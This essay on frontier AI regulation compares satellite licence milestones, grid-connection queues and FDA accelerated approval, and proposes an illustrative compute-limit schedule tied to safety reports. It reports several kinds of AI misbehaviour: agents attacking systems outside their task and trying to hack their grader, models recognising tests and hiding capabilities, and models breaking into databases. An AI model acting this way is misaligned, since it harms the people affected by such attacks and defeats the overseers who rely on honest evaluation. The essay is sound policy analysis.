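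An AI regulator would mostly want safety milestones, because developers need no encouragement to build. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that had to release a model by June or lose its permission would have a reason to cut its testing short in May. Deployment milestones make sense only where a developer holds something that others could use, such as government-funded computing time. Requiring the developer to use that time or give it up would prevent waste but would not improve safety.

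If a developer must submit evidence only before a further step, such as training a larger model, it can take as long as it needs. But if it never takes another step, it never has to submit anything, even if users have found ways around the safeguards on its existing models. A requirement with fixed dates, such as a new report every six months, covers those models, but it also encourages the developer to submit whatever it has on the last day. Smith's proposed licence conditions combine the two approaches.

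### What a regulator could check

Satellite regulators count objects that anyone with tracking data can find. AI safety evidence consists of documents and test scores, and checking that these exist is usually easier than checking that they are right.

| Evidence | Fairly easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Outside test results | Who ran which test on which version, and the score | Whether the tests cover the dangers that matter |
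| Security audit | Whether the promised protections are in place | Whether they would stop a capable government |
| Incident reports | Whether the developer reported a known incident on time | Whether it missed or hid others |
| Safety case | Whether each claim has evidence behind it | Whether the argument as a whole is sound |
| Published evaluations | Whether they appeared before the release | Whether the developer tested hard enough |

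Of the possible AI milestones, security audits are the most like counting satellites, because an auditor can see whether a developer restricts access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), guards against disloyal employees and trains in a secure facility. Smith wanted licences to require all three. Companies' record on voluntary promises is a good reason to audit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that companies kept their promises on weight security least well and those on marking AI-generated content best. Audit findings would have to stay partly secret, because a list of weaknesses would help thieves. Competitors therefore could not check them the way satellite operators can check each other's milestone reports.

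The value of an outside test depends on the tester having access to the version that customers will use. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that some developers ran their own final safety tests on the released version, while others did not say whether they had. Testers must also protect the scoring from tampering. In a 2026 incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, and Amodei writes that they also tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance.

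A quarter without incident reports may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody was looking. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and broken into external databases, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent. A milestone that penalized a high number of incidents would give developers a reason to monitor less. The milestone should instead require developers to report incidents promptly, however many there are.

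A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same structure. It makes eight numbered claims about the danger that Anthropic's models might pursue their own aims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that expected harm from known problems is low, then sets out the evidence and limitations. Several of the conclusions are only that something is "somewhat unlikely". A regulator reviewing such a document would have to decide how low the probability must be for the system to be safe enough, whereas ITU staff only have to compare the number of satellites deployed with a fixed threshold.

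Outsiders can most easily check whether a developer has published its evaluations, usually in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. They can't easily tell from the card what the developer left out, but evaluators inside the company can. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to staff from METR, a research group that tests frontier models, and from SecureBio and Accenture. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Under a milestone rule, the regulator should choose these evaluators, because an evaluator who needs the developer's goodwill to stay has some reason to be lenient.

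### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below is an invented illustration, not a proposal from any government or company. It borrows from Resolution 35, under which the ITU trims a late constellation to ten times, then twice, then exactly the number of satellites deployed. An AI regulator could limit the size of a developer's next training run in the same way:

L = m × R

Here L is the limit, R is the number of computing operations in the developer's largest run with an accepted safety report, and m is the multiple. The multiple is 10 for a developer that has delivered every report on time. For a developer with an accepted report on a run of 10²⁶ operations, the limits are:

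| Record | Multiple | Largest permitted next run |
|---|---|---|
| All reports on time | 10 | 10²⁷ |
| One report missed | 2 | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Two reports missed | 1 | 10²⁶ |

Suppose the developer must file an updated report every January and July. If it misses July's, it can no longer go straight to 10²⁷ operations. It can at most double the size of its training runs each time, so getting there takes four runs instead of one, with an accepted report after each of the first three. If it also misses January's, it can train any number of models at 10²⁶ operations but none larger. Its authorization continues under these tighter limits, and its present models stay on sale. The regulator can therefore apply the penalty without cutting off customers, avoiding the difficulty that arose with Amazon's satellites.

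A late report lowers the multiple, while a report that the regulator rejects leaves R unchanged. A developer that trains a model with 10²⁷ operations and cannot show that it is safe enough may try again at that size but may not go on to 10²⁸.

The formula needs some additions to work. A newcomer has no accepted run to multiply by ten, so the regulator would have to let anyone train up to a certain size without a report. If that size were 10²⁵, a newcomer would need two accepted reports to reach 10²⁷. The regulator also needs a rule for restoring the multiple. If handing in the overdue report were enough, a developer between training runs could ignore every deadline and catch up the week before it wanted the higher limit. It would be better to require the next report on time as well.

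The regulator needs a deadline too. The ITU took nine months to publish its finding on the British filing THEO, and a developer should not have to wait that long because the regulator is understaffed. But if a missed deadline counted as acceptance, an understaffed regulator would end up accepting whatever it had not reviewed in time.

A more serious weakness is that the multiple of ten has no firm basis in the AI schedule. In Resolution 35 it follows from the 10 per cent target, but here it is a guess about how far evidence on one model holds for a model trained with ten times the computing power. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If they do, a multiple of ten is too generous even for a developer with a perfect record.

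Computing power is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Better training methods get more out of the same number of operations, so a developer held at 10²⁶ operations could still release a more capable model each year, though the cap would slow its progress.

Amodei has suggested two ways of slowing AI development that resemble parts of this schedule. According to Johnson, a government could limit the computing power companies use for AI research, or block training and release until a developer has matching safeguards. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. The schedule combines the two by raising the computing limit when a developer provides evidence of safety.

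### Token evaluations

A developer facing this schedule would want its reports accepted with as little effort as possible. It could file a report with the right headings but tests too weak to find anything, much as a satellite operator might launch one satellite to meet a milestone for a constellation of thousands. Vague rules make this easier. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The scores were low, and many commitments were so vague that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept them.

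OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, shows how a vague rule can lead to a dispute. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the nonprofit watchdog The Midas Project, argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026) and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

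OpenAI may have intended that meaning, but it wrote the rule and settled the doubt in its own favour on the day the other reading would have put it at a disadvantage. A regulator could avoid such disputes by answering questions about the wording before a developer starts testing.

A second dispute concerns missing content. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that California's law requires, and promised in it to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers for GPT-5.6, its earlier preview or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under an older internal framework, and had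 given Astra that framework's highest rating for cyber risk.

That answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, where the public got a different kind of rating, but poor for loss of control, which the older framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. An AI regulator could treat a report that lacks a required part as missed, just as the ITU disregards evasive answers. In the illustrative schedule, that omission would cut the next training run from 10²⁷ operations to 2 × 10²⁶, which matters far more to a large developer than California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

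### One report for several models

OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more computing power per answer. The Pro version appears to use the same weights as the ordinary version, but it works through a problem several times in parallel and picks the best result. When OpenAI released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the safety report for o3. Mahajan and a co-author pointed out in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking.

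They had noticed the practice by accident, when they ran a biology test on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper version they had meant to use, and it scored markedly higher. They thought GPT-5.4 Pro was highly unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they objected that nobody outside OpenAI could see how much more it could do. After readers pointed out earlier cases, they corrected their post to acknowledge that Pro was probably not a separate model.

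Reusing a report is often sensible. OpenAI did not repeat most of its GPT-5 tests on the Pro version, explaining that the ordinary version's results were "strong proxies" for Pro's. It did repeat the biological tests, because the ordinary version was already near the "High" threshold and the extra computing power could raise the score. A regulator could adopt this sound rule by requiring each report to list the versions and dangers it covers, and requiring the developer to test again wherever a stronger version might cross a threshold. The ITU similarly keeps a separate count for each frequency band.

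Anthropic's risk report also covers several models in one document, with most of the argument about two of them and a separate section for the rest. This is harder for an outsider to follow than one report per model, but it avoids much repetition. It becomes a problem only if readers accept a weak argument about one model along with a strong argument about another.

### Splitting, inflating, moving and arriving early

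No law yet caps the size of a training run, so we can only predict how developers would respond to a cap, based on how satellite operators behaved and on the incentives in the schedule.

The easiest way around a cap on training compute is to split the training into several runs. A developer limited to 2 × 10²⁶ operations could finish a run of that size, declare it complete and start another from the resulting weights. After five such runs, the model has received 10²⁷ operations of training. The regulator can prevent this by adding up all the operations used to train a model and its predecessors. California's law already counts fine-tuning and other later changes towards its threshold. Training on a larger model's answers is harder to count, since the developer may have got them from another company.

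Developers can also dispute whether a rule covers a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model", although it outperformed some of the company's current models at programming. OpenAI could decide this itself because no law then defined the term for it. A threshold set in computing operations leaves less room for such judgments, but it gives developers a reason to stop just short of it.

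Satellite operators inflate their requests. Under the schedule, a developer's limit depends on its accepted runs rather than on a request, but the developer could inflate those runs. It might spend 10²⁷ operations training a model only on weather records, get an easy safety report accepted, and then claim a limit of 10²⁸ for its next general-purpose model. This would be expensive if the weather model had no other use, but a company that wanted the model anyway would pay nothing extra, like SpaceX with its Norwegian filings. The regulator should therefore count only general-purpose models towards R.

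A developer could also choose to train in a country that has no limit or whose officials accept weak reports, as satellite operators choose which government files for them. Rules on sales are hard to escape this way. The EU's duties apply to models on the European market wherever they were trained, much like the FCC's milestones for foreign systems. A government could similarly keep out any model whose training exceeded the limit. It would have less power over a company that trained a model abroad and used it only for its own research, which is the use that worries Amodei most.

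AI companies can benefit from releasing a model early, much as satellite operators can from filing early, because the EU's AI Act gives extra time to models that were already on the market in August 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and would have gained that time if it offered the model in Europe immediately. The timing alone doesn't show that xAI had the European date in mind.

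If the schedule exempted training runs already under way, many runs would start just before it took effect. Some might consist of little more than a project name and a block of reserved machines, the AI equivalent of a paper satellite. To prevent this, the regulator could exempt only finished models and apply the limit to every run that ended after the law took effect, regardless of when it began.

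### Dates that companies set themselves

Companies have already promised safety work by particular dates without being legally required to. In May 2024, sixteen of them signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four joined later. The signatories agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds for intolerable risk and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model below them (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

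That February, the Midas Project found that most of the original sixteen signatories had missed some part of the promise. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) lists Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with a published framework, though xAI's was only a draft. Of the remaining signatories, six had published nothing, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted twelve that December, so eight of the twenty signatories had not delivered ten months after the deadline. Those eight were all three Chinese signatories and five companies from elsewhere.

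Most of the missing companies were not among those with the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had frameworks. But some of the companies that had published frameworks then failed to report on particular models. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling it its most capable model, and had still released no safety report by 9 April (Fortune, 2025). Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that xAI had given itself until 10 May to finish its draft framework and missed that date as well. Nolan (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 two months later without a system card, although the company said it had tested the model internally.

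Anthropic has done better with at least one dated goal. In February 2026 it undertook to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match the combined findings of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of its reward programmes from April to September. This is close to a real safety milestone, with a date, a stated test and a public result. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the outcome, and it would have faced no penalty for failing.

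EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027.

A company that writes its own rules can also change them before they become inconvenient. Anthropic brought three new versions of its main safety policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. It published a marked-up comparison with each one, and some revisions may well have been improvements. A milestone regime still could not let developers revise their own requirements, because a developer could then avoid missing one by rewriting it in the month before it fell due.

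The Midas Project concluded in July 2026 that companies seem to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. In September, however, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Anthropic has postponed its next training run and has also paused the release of new models until it improves the filters that detect misuse. Neither kind of evidence is a fair sample, since a watchdog looks for broken promises and companies announce their own restraint. The delays also followed a summer of incidents that made politicians and the public much more suspicious of AI companies. A regulator could not count on the same restraint in a quieter year, which is a good reason to attach a penalty to the date.

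### Models that recognise tests

A frontier model can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use, whereas a satellite stays in the same orbit whether or not anyone is tracking it. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations that this awareness of being tested "may be more prevalent than we believe", and that the models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company thinks.

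A satisfactory result may therefore describe only how the model behaves in tests, even if the developer is honest and the tester is competent. Under the schedule, the regulator would accept the report and raise the limit tenfold, with neither side aware of the problem. This differs from satellite licensing, where operators have deceived regulators without any contribution from the satellites themselves.

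Third-party tests, published evaluations and safety cases all depend on how a model behaves when tested. Security audits do not, and records of ordinary use depend on it much less. Researchers can also study a model's internal workings for signs that its behaviour in a test is not typical. A regulator could reject any report that relied on test scores alone. It could also withdraw its acceptance of a report if later incidents contradicted it, which would lower R and so reduce the size of the next permitted run.

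## Does the comparison hold? The argument premise by premise

The illustrative schedule assumes that milestones would influence AI developers in roughly the way they influence satellite operators. The argument for that assumption has five premises:

1. An authorization is valuable, and a company can hold it without earning it.
2. A regulator can observe the holder's progress cheaply.
3. What the regulator measures tracks the purpose of the rule.
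4. The penalty is credible, because companies expect the regulator to impose it.
5. Withdrawing the right undoes the harm.

If all five premises were true of frontier AI, milestones would discipline its developers. The premises are largely true of a single geostationary satellite. Companies want the slot, tracking data show whether a satellite is in it, and a working satellite there is what the regulator wanted. The FCC has voided the licences of companies that launched nothing, and the next operator can use an empty slot as if nobody had held it before. The premises fit satellite constellations less well, and they fit frontier AI even less well.

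### Rationed and unrationed permits

An idle satellite claim blocks other operators, but an unused permit to train an AI model blocks nobody if the government licenses every developer that meets its conditions. Such permits are unrationed, whereas rationed permits come from a fixed supply, so each one granted leaves less for the next applicant.

The FCC makes the same distinction among satellite operators. It requires a bond only from operators in processing rounds, because the priority they get "can create incentives for speculative systems". By that reasoning, an AI licence that isn't rationed needs no protection against warehousing either.

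Governments might later ration AI permits by licensing only a few companies or by capping the combined computing power that all companies may use for training. Each company would then have a reason to claim a share early and keep it. A separate limit for each company, as in the illustrative schedule, would not ration anything, because one company's training run does not reduce another's limit.

A company could also hold an AI licence without earning it in another sense, because the evidence that justified the licence goes out of date as users find ways around the model's safeguards or connect it to new software that makes it more capable. A deadline for fresh evidence addresses this whether or not licences are scarce. The premise therefore holds for AI, but only if "earning" a licence means continuing to show that the model is safe. The shortage of spectrum justifies deadlines for satellites,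 but it does not support this version of the premise.

### The queue for electricity

AI companies already compete for one rationed permission, a place in the queue for a grid connection. A local network can supply only so much power, and its operator has to plan around the capacity that others have already reserved. This makes the queue a good test of whether AI companies would hold a scarce right without using it.

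Contracted requests for grid connections in Britain rose from 41 gigawatts (GW) in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem. About 73 GW of that was for some 315 data centres. Great Britain's peak electricity demand in 2025 was 45 GW. About 2 GW of data centres had a connection in November 2026, according to *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026).

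Ofgem's explanation is close to the ITU's account of overfiling. A place in the queue is cheap to get and keep, and land with planning permission and a grid connection is worth far more than land without them. Developers hold several sites in case some fail. Some never intend to build, and can make a good return by selling one site out of many. Every extra request makes capacity scarcer, which raises the value of a place and attracts more requests. At least 9 GW of the data centres had entered the queue as battery projects.

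Texas has the same problem on a larger scale. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, had connection requests for about 474 GW in August 2026, roughly 90 per cent of them from data centres, according to the trade outlet Utility Dive. Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, had data centre requests for 293 GW, almost nine times the most its network has ever carried. Power plants and batteries join similar queues. Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026) also cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory count of those projects. By the end of 2025, three quarters of the capacity that had entered the queues between 2000 and 2020 had been withdrawn, and only 13 per cent was operating. In 2002, the ITU expected about the same share of its new satellite systems to be launched.

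Many of the companies in these queues deal in land and have never trained a model, so the figures are weak evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic would treat a scarce training permit. The figures do show that cheap claims on a scarce resource attract speculators in the AI industry as readily as they did in the satellite industry.

### Deposits and readiness milestones

Ofgem has proposed two remedies, both familiar from satellite licensing. The first is a returnable fee for projects above 40 megawatts (MW). The fee would be between £237,500 and £712,500 per MW, or 2.5 to 7.5 per cent of the average cost of building a data centre. A developer would have to provide security for the full amount when it accepts a connection offer, and would forfeit that amount if it abandoned the project.

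A developer that held ten places of 100 MW each, hoping to build on one, would have to provide security of between £238 million and £713 million, and giving up the other nine would cost it about £214 million to £641 million. An operator that abandons nine out of ten ITU filings loses only the processing fees. The British fee also grows with the size of the claim, whereas the FCC decided against scaling its satellite bond in this way. Forfeited money would go towards reducing network charges for consumers, who bear the cost of speculation, while forfeited FCC bonds go to the US Treasury.

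The second remedy is a set of milestones, and a project that missed one could lose its place:

| Stage | What the data centre developer must show |
|---|---|
| Soon after accepting the offer | A non-binding agreement with a user of the computing power, or a plan to operate the site itself |
| Before construction | An order for transformers, switchgear or similar equipment |
| Before the final commitment to build | Funding and an independently certified design, plus a binding customer if the site is for lease or sale |

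Ofgem's preferred version of the last test would require customers to commit to at least 20 per cent of the computing power for a year. The FCC also tried contract milestones but dropped them in 2015 after years of arguing over what the contracts meant. Ofgem's first test looks especially weak, because one cloud company could sign non-binding agreements with several developers even if it needs only one data centre. Companies also warned Ofgem that the problem is circular, because customers won't commit until the connection is certain. Ofgem intended to decide on the package later in 2026, and in late November the fee was still a proposal.

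In July 2025 Ohio's utilities commission ordered the utility AEP Ohio to write separate terms for data centres (PUCO, 2025). The law firm Vorys explains that a data centre must now pay for up to 85 per cent of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. The contract allows up to four years for the site to reach full demand and then runs for at least another eight. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* also requires collateral worth half the minimum charges over the whole contract, except from customers with strong credit ratings and plenty of cash.

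Before the new terms, 50 customers had asked AEP Ohio for 30 GW (Tomich, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, 2026). When the utility asked them to pay for an engineering study, customers with projects totaling about 13 GW agreed (The Marietta Times, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, 2026). By February 2026, customers had signed contracts for 5,642 MW (New Project Media, *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*), so more than 80 per cent of the original demand had disappeared once customers had to pay to keep it.

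Some of the missing 24 GW may have come from genuine developers who found easier terms in another state, much as satellite operators choose which government files for them. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association also complained that at least 3.3 GW of the 13 GW forecast was still speculative "paper demand", according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*.

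BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a review of grid policies in 17 markets, found stronger evidence for financial commitments than for readiness requirements. It cited Ohio in support of financial commitments and found almost no evidence that strict readiness tests speed up connections, though it considered most of the policies too new to judge. Clearing a queue may also help those who remain less than they expect. *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) reports that Britain's broader reform cut its queue from more than 700 GW to 283 GW, but that 210 of the 340 projects with protected dates are still getting a new date or connection point.

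If governments ever ration AI permits, the evidence from Ohio favours requiring developers to put money at risk in proportion to what they reserve. A deposit would mainly keep out companies with little cash if permits are not rationed.

### The cost of checking

Texas found that checking even simple facts about a data centre takes a lot of work. Utility Dive reported that in June 2026 ERCOT expected to let projects prove their readiness with a statement from an affiliate. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre's request to connect to the grid. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that developers could lose access to the grid if they failed to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community.

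ERCOT sent questions to 465 large projects and got 433 responses. Nexithon Technologies reports that ERCOT then had to ask 80 per cent of the developers for more information. Many had not proved that they controlled their site or had ordered equipment, and it was often unclear how much security they had posted. ERCOT could not continue with its first batch of connections until it finished the audit, which it expected to do on 10 December. Developers with complete paperwork therefore had to wait as well.

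Computing power would be the easiest thing for an AI regulator to measure, since developers already have to estimate it under European and Californian law. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that there are several ways to count it. The regulator must decide whether to count work repeated when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, whether to include the computing power used to produce artificial training data, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. Developers would choose the method that kept them just under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to respond with audits that burden everyone without making models safer.

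These difficulties matter less when each limit is many times higher than the last. In 2025, industry observers estimated that the later stages of training took 10 to 20 per cent of a model's total computing power. Leaving them out would lower the count for a run of 10²⁶ operations by a fifth at most, which would hardly affect a developer whose next limit is ten times higher but would matter more if that limit were only double. A regulator can also publish its counting rules before anyone starts training, as the ITU did when it replaced "regular operation" with 90 days in the slot.

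Checking safety evidence is much harder, partly because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. The small size of the industry helps. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier, whereas ERCOT had to question 257 developers and the ITU receives hundreds of filings a year. A regulator overseeing ten companies could afford to keep a team of specialists at each, if it could hire them. Observation would cost more than tracking a satellite, but little compared with what the companies spend on training.

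### Rewarding haste

The number of satellites in orbit is an imperfect measure of spectrum use, but it is close to what the regulator wants. In AI, a duty to deploy by a set date would reward haste, so a milestone has to require evidence before the developer can take the next step.

The reversed rule can keep much of the satellite rule's structure. A regulator can still publish the dates in advance, require a report on each, and fix the consequences of missing one, including graded cuts like the ITU's. But a satellite operator that does nothing misses its milestone, and its right is then cut back to what it has built. An AI developer can stop training new models without breaking the rule, as long as it updates its old reports, and its right expands to cover what it has shown to be safe. In practice this is a series of approvals with deadlines, which is quite different from a rule against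 leaving spectrum idle.

An AI regulator would also get much less help from competitors than a satellite regulator does. A satellite operator that exposes a rival's idle claim may be able to use the spectrum. An AI developer that exposes a weakness in a rival's safety report gains a few months' lead at best, and invites the same scrutiny of its own reports. All the developers would have an interest in lenient tests, whereas a satellite operator's view of how strict a milestone should be depends on whether it or a rival is late.

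Developers would still feel some pressure to hurry, because they couldn't start their next training run until the regulator accepted a report. But they could also finish the report sooner by hiring more testers and starting them earlier. Today a company that tests more thoroughly usually just releases later. Under a safety milestone, slow or careless testing would delay the next model, so companies would have a reason to spend money on testing.

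It is less certain that a quantity regulators can count would track danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No research had shown that models above this threshold were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, almost certainly fell below it but outperformed many frontier models at programming. Such models also do better with more computing power to think about each answer, which a training threshold doesn't count.

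Ball and Ramakrishnan's view of AI regulation suggests a partial answer. They think its chief task, at least for now, is to help governments and the public understand risks that remain uncertain and disputed. A duty to deliver evidence every six months serves that purpose even if the threshold is in the wrong place. The argument gives much less support to an automatic cap on computing power, because a developer could stay within the cap and still build a more dangerous model. A regulator that kept the cap would need to tighten it when the reports gave cause for concern.

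### Regulators and a few large companies

The FCC was lenient with Amazon Leo mainly because it wanted a second company to compete with SpaceX. An AI regulator would have less reason to be lenient. With five to ten developers at the frontier, several of them only months apart, the public could manage without one company's next model. If the penalty left existing models on sale, customers would lose even less. The American government has also shown that it will act against a leading developer, by imposing export controls on two of Anthropic's models. But a penalty is credible only if companies can predict it, and those controls did not depend on any published condition.

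Governments also depend on AI companies because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, they have little technical expertise of their own in this field. The FCC can count Amazon's satellites without Amazon's help, but an AI regulator may need a company's staff to explain the evidence it is judging, and losing their cooperation would hurt the regulator.

Electricity regulators also relax their requirements for large customers. Texas reduced the non-refundable fees when it approved its rules for the first batch of data centres (Webb 2026, *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers*). Ohio exempts customers with the best credit from posting collateral. Utilities in the United States earn a return on the networks they build, which gives them a reason to believe large forecasts. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci 2026) lists this profit model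 among the factors complicating the campaign against speculative projects.

An AI regulator would benefit from testing more often than the FCC does. The FCC judges a constellation twice in nine years, and by the time it makes each decision, billions of dollars are involved. Twice-yearly reports would give an AI regulator eighteen decisions about each developer over the same period. It could impose a small penalty in January and lift it in July, which is politically much easier than stranding a fleet of satellites. It would also soon have a compliance record for every major developer. Ofgem considered a track-record test for data centre developers but dropped it for now because newcomers have no record to examine.

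But a company a few months ahead of its rivals could lose its lead during six months at a lower training limit, so even this seemingly small penalty would be worth a long lawsuit. FiberTower, with much less money, kept most of its claims in court for years. The penalty would therefore need to take effect during an appeal, at least when the only question is whether a report arrived on time.

### What a regulator can take back

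When a satellite claim lapses, the spectrum is as good as it was before. The harm consisted of blocking rivals, so it ends with the claim. Those rivals have lost years, but they can use the frequencies the next day.

AI regulators worry about other kinds of harm, such as a cyberattack carried out with a model's help. Withdrawing permission after the attack doesn't help the victim. It can only prevent further attacks, and whether it does depends on who has the model's weights. If customers use the model through the developer's own computers, the developer can switch it off. If the weights have been released or stolen, anyone with a copy can keep running and modifying the model, whatever the regulator does to the developer.

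A regulator can still withdraw permission for future activities, like the next training run, and for things the developer controls, like a hosted service or the use of a model in its own research. The premise holds well enough in these cases, although withdrawing permission can only prevent further harm. It fails completely for released weights. No later milestone can help there, so the regulator has to ask for all its evidence before the release.

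Satellite regulators also face a problem they cannot undo by cutting back a licence, because a satellite that breaks up leaves debris in orbit for years. The FCC addresses this by requiring a debris plan before final authorization, not through milestones. An AI regulator could likewise require separate approval for the release of weights, with a higher standard of evidence than for a hosted model. Developers of open models would rightly object that they face a stricter rule than their closed rivals, but the regulator can still restrict a hosted model after deployment, whereas it cannot recall released weights.

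Satellite milestones also come too late to suit frontier AI, falling between six and fourteen years after the clock starts. OpenAI released at least three models between February and June 2026. A company releasing a model every three months would release 24 before a constellation operator reached its first FCC milestone in a processing round. For frontier AI, the milestone and the regulator's decision both have to come within months, or the decision will often concern a model that the developer has already replaced.

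Grid connections are more like satellites in this respect. Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist report in *Large Load Reform* that developers in some American regions wait up to seven years for a connection. A rule can therefore set satellite-style construction deadlines for data centres, but not for the models inside them.

### Accelerated drug approval

Drug regulators have a form of conditional authorization that depends on evidence instead of use. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on an early measure, such as how often tumours shrink. The measure only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The manufacturer can sell the drug, but must then run confirmatory trials to show that patients do benefit. If the trials fail, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

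This already points in the direction AI rules need. It doesn't depend on scarcity, since one company's approval takes nothing from another. It also deals with an incentive AI developers would have after releasing a model. A company already selling its product has little to gain from a test that might end sales.

The record shows how strong that incentive is. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* describes concerns about delayed confirmatory trials and slow withdrawals after trials fail. In the meantime, doctors may prescribe a drug widely for a use in which it later turns out to do more harm than good. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* followed 14 accelerated approvals from the more recent part of its study period:

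| Outcome at the time of the study | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Still waiting for full approval | 10 |
| Full approval | 1 |
| Withdrawn | 3 |

Some of the ten may have been too recent to have finished their trials. One of the three withdrawals was infigratinib, a bile duct cancer drug. The FDA approved it in May 2021 after a study with no comparison group, in which tumours shrank in 23 per cent of patients. The company later asked to withdraw it.

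*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer approvals that had moved from accelerated to full approval by August 2024. The drugs with the greatest benefit tended to finish their trials first, and those with low benefit or safety concerns at the start tended to take longer. The study concludes that doctors and patients should treat a delay as a warning. Part of the pattern may arise only because a trial needs more patients and time to detect a small benefit. Even so, the pattern supports the illustrative schedule's rule of tightening a developer's limit when a report is late, without waiting for the report's findings.

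Congress reformed the system in December 2022 through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The earlier procedure for withdrawing an approval was lengthy and gave the FDA little room to act, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*. The act created a faster procedure, with a quick appeal for the manufacturer, and the FDA published detailed guidance on it in December 2024. The act also lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants the approval, and requires manufacturers to report progress every 180 days. It took thirty years to add these safeguards. An AI law could include them from the start by requiring a developer to have its longer-term tests running before release and to report on them twice a year.

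Buyers can provide a second check. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, considered whether to pay for it and similar drugs. *A review of public comments* on that question found that most of those discussing the evidence said it didn't show a benefit to patients. Medicare restricted payment for aducanumab to patients in clinical trials. A government that buys AI services could likewise refuse to use a model whose safety reports were overdue, without ordering it off the market.

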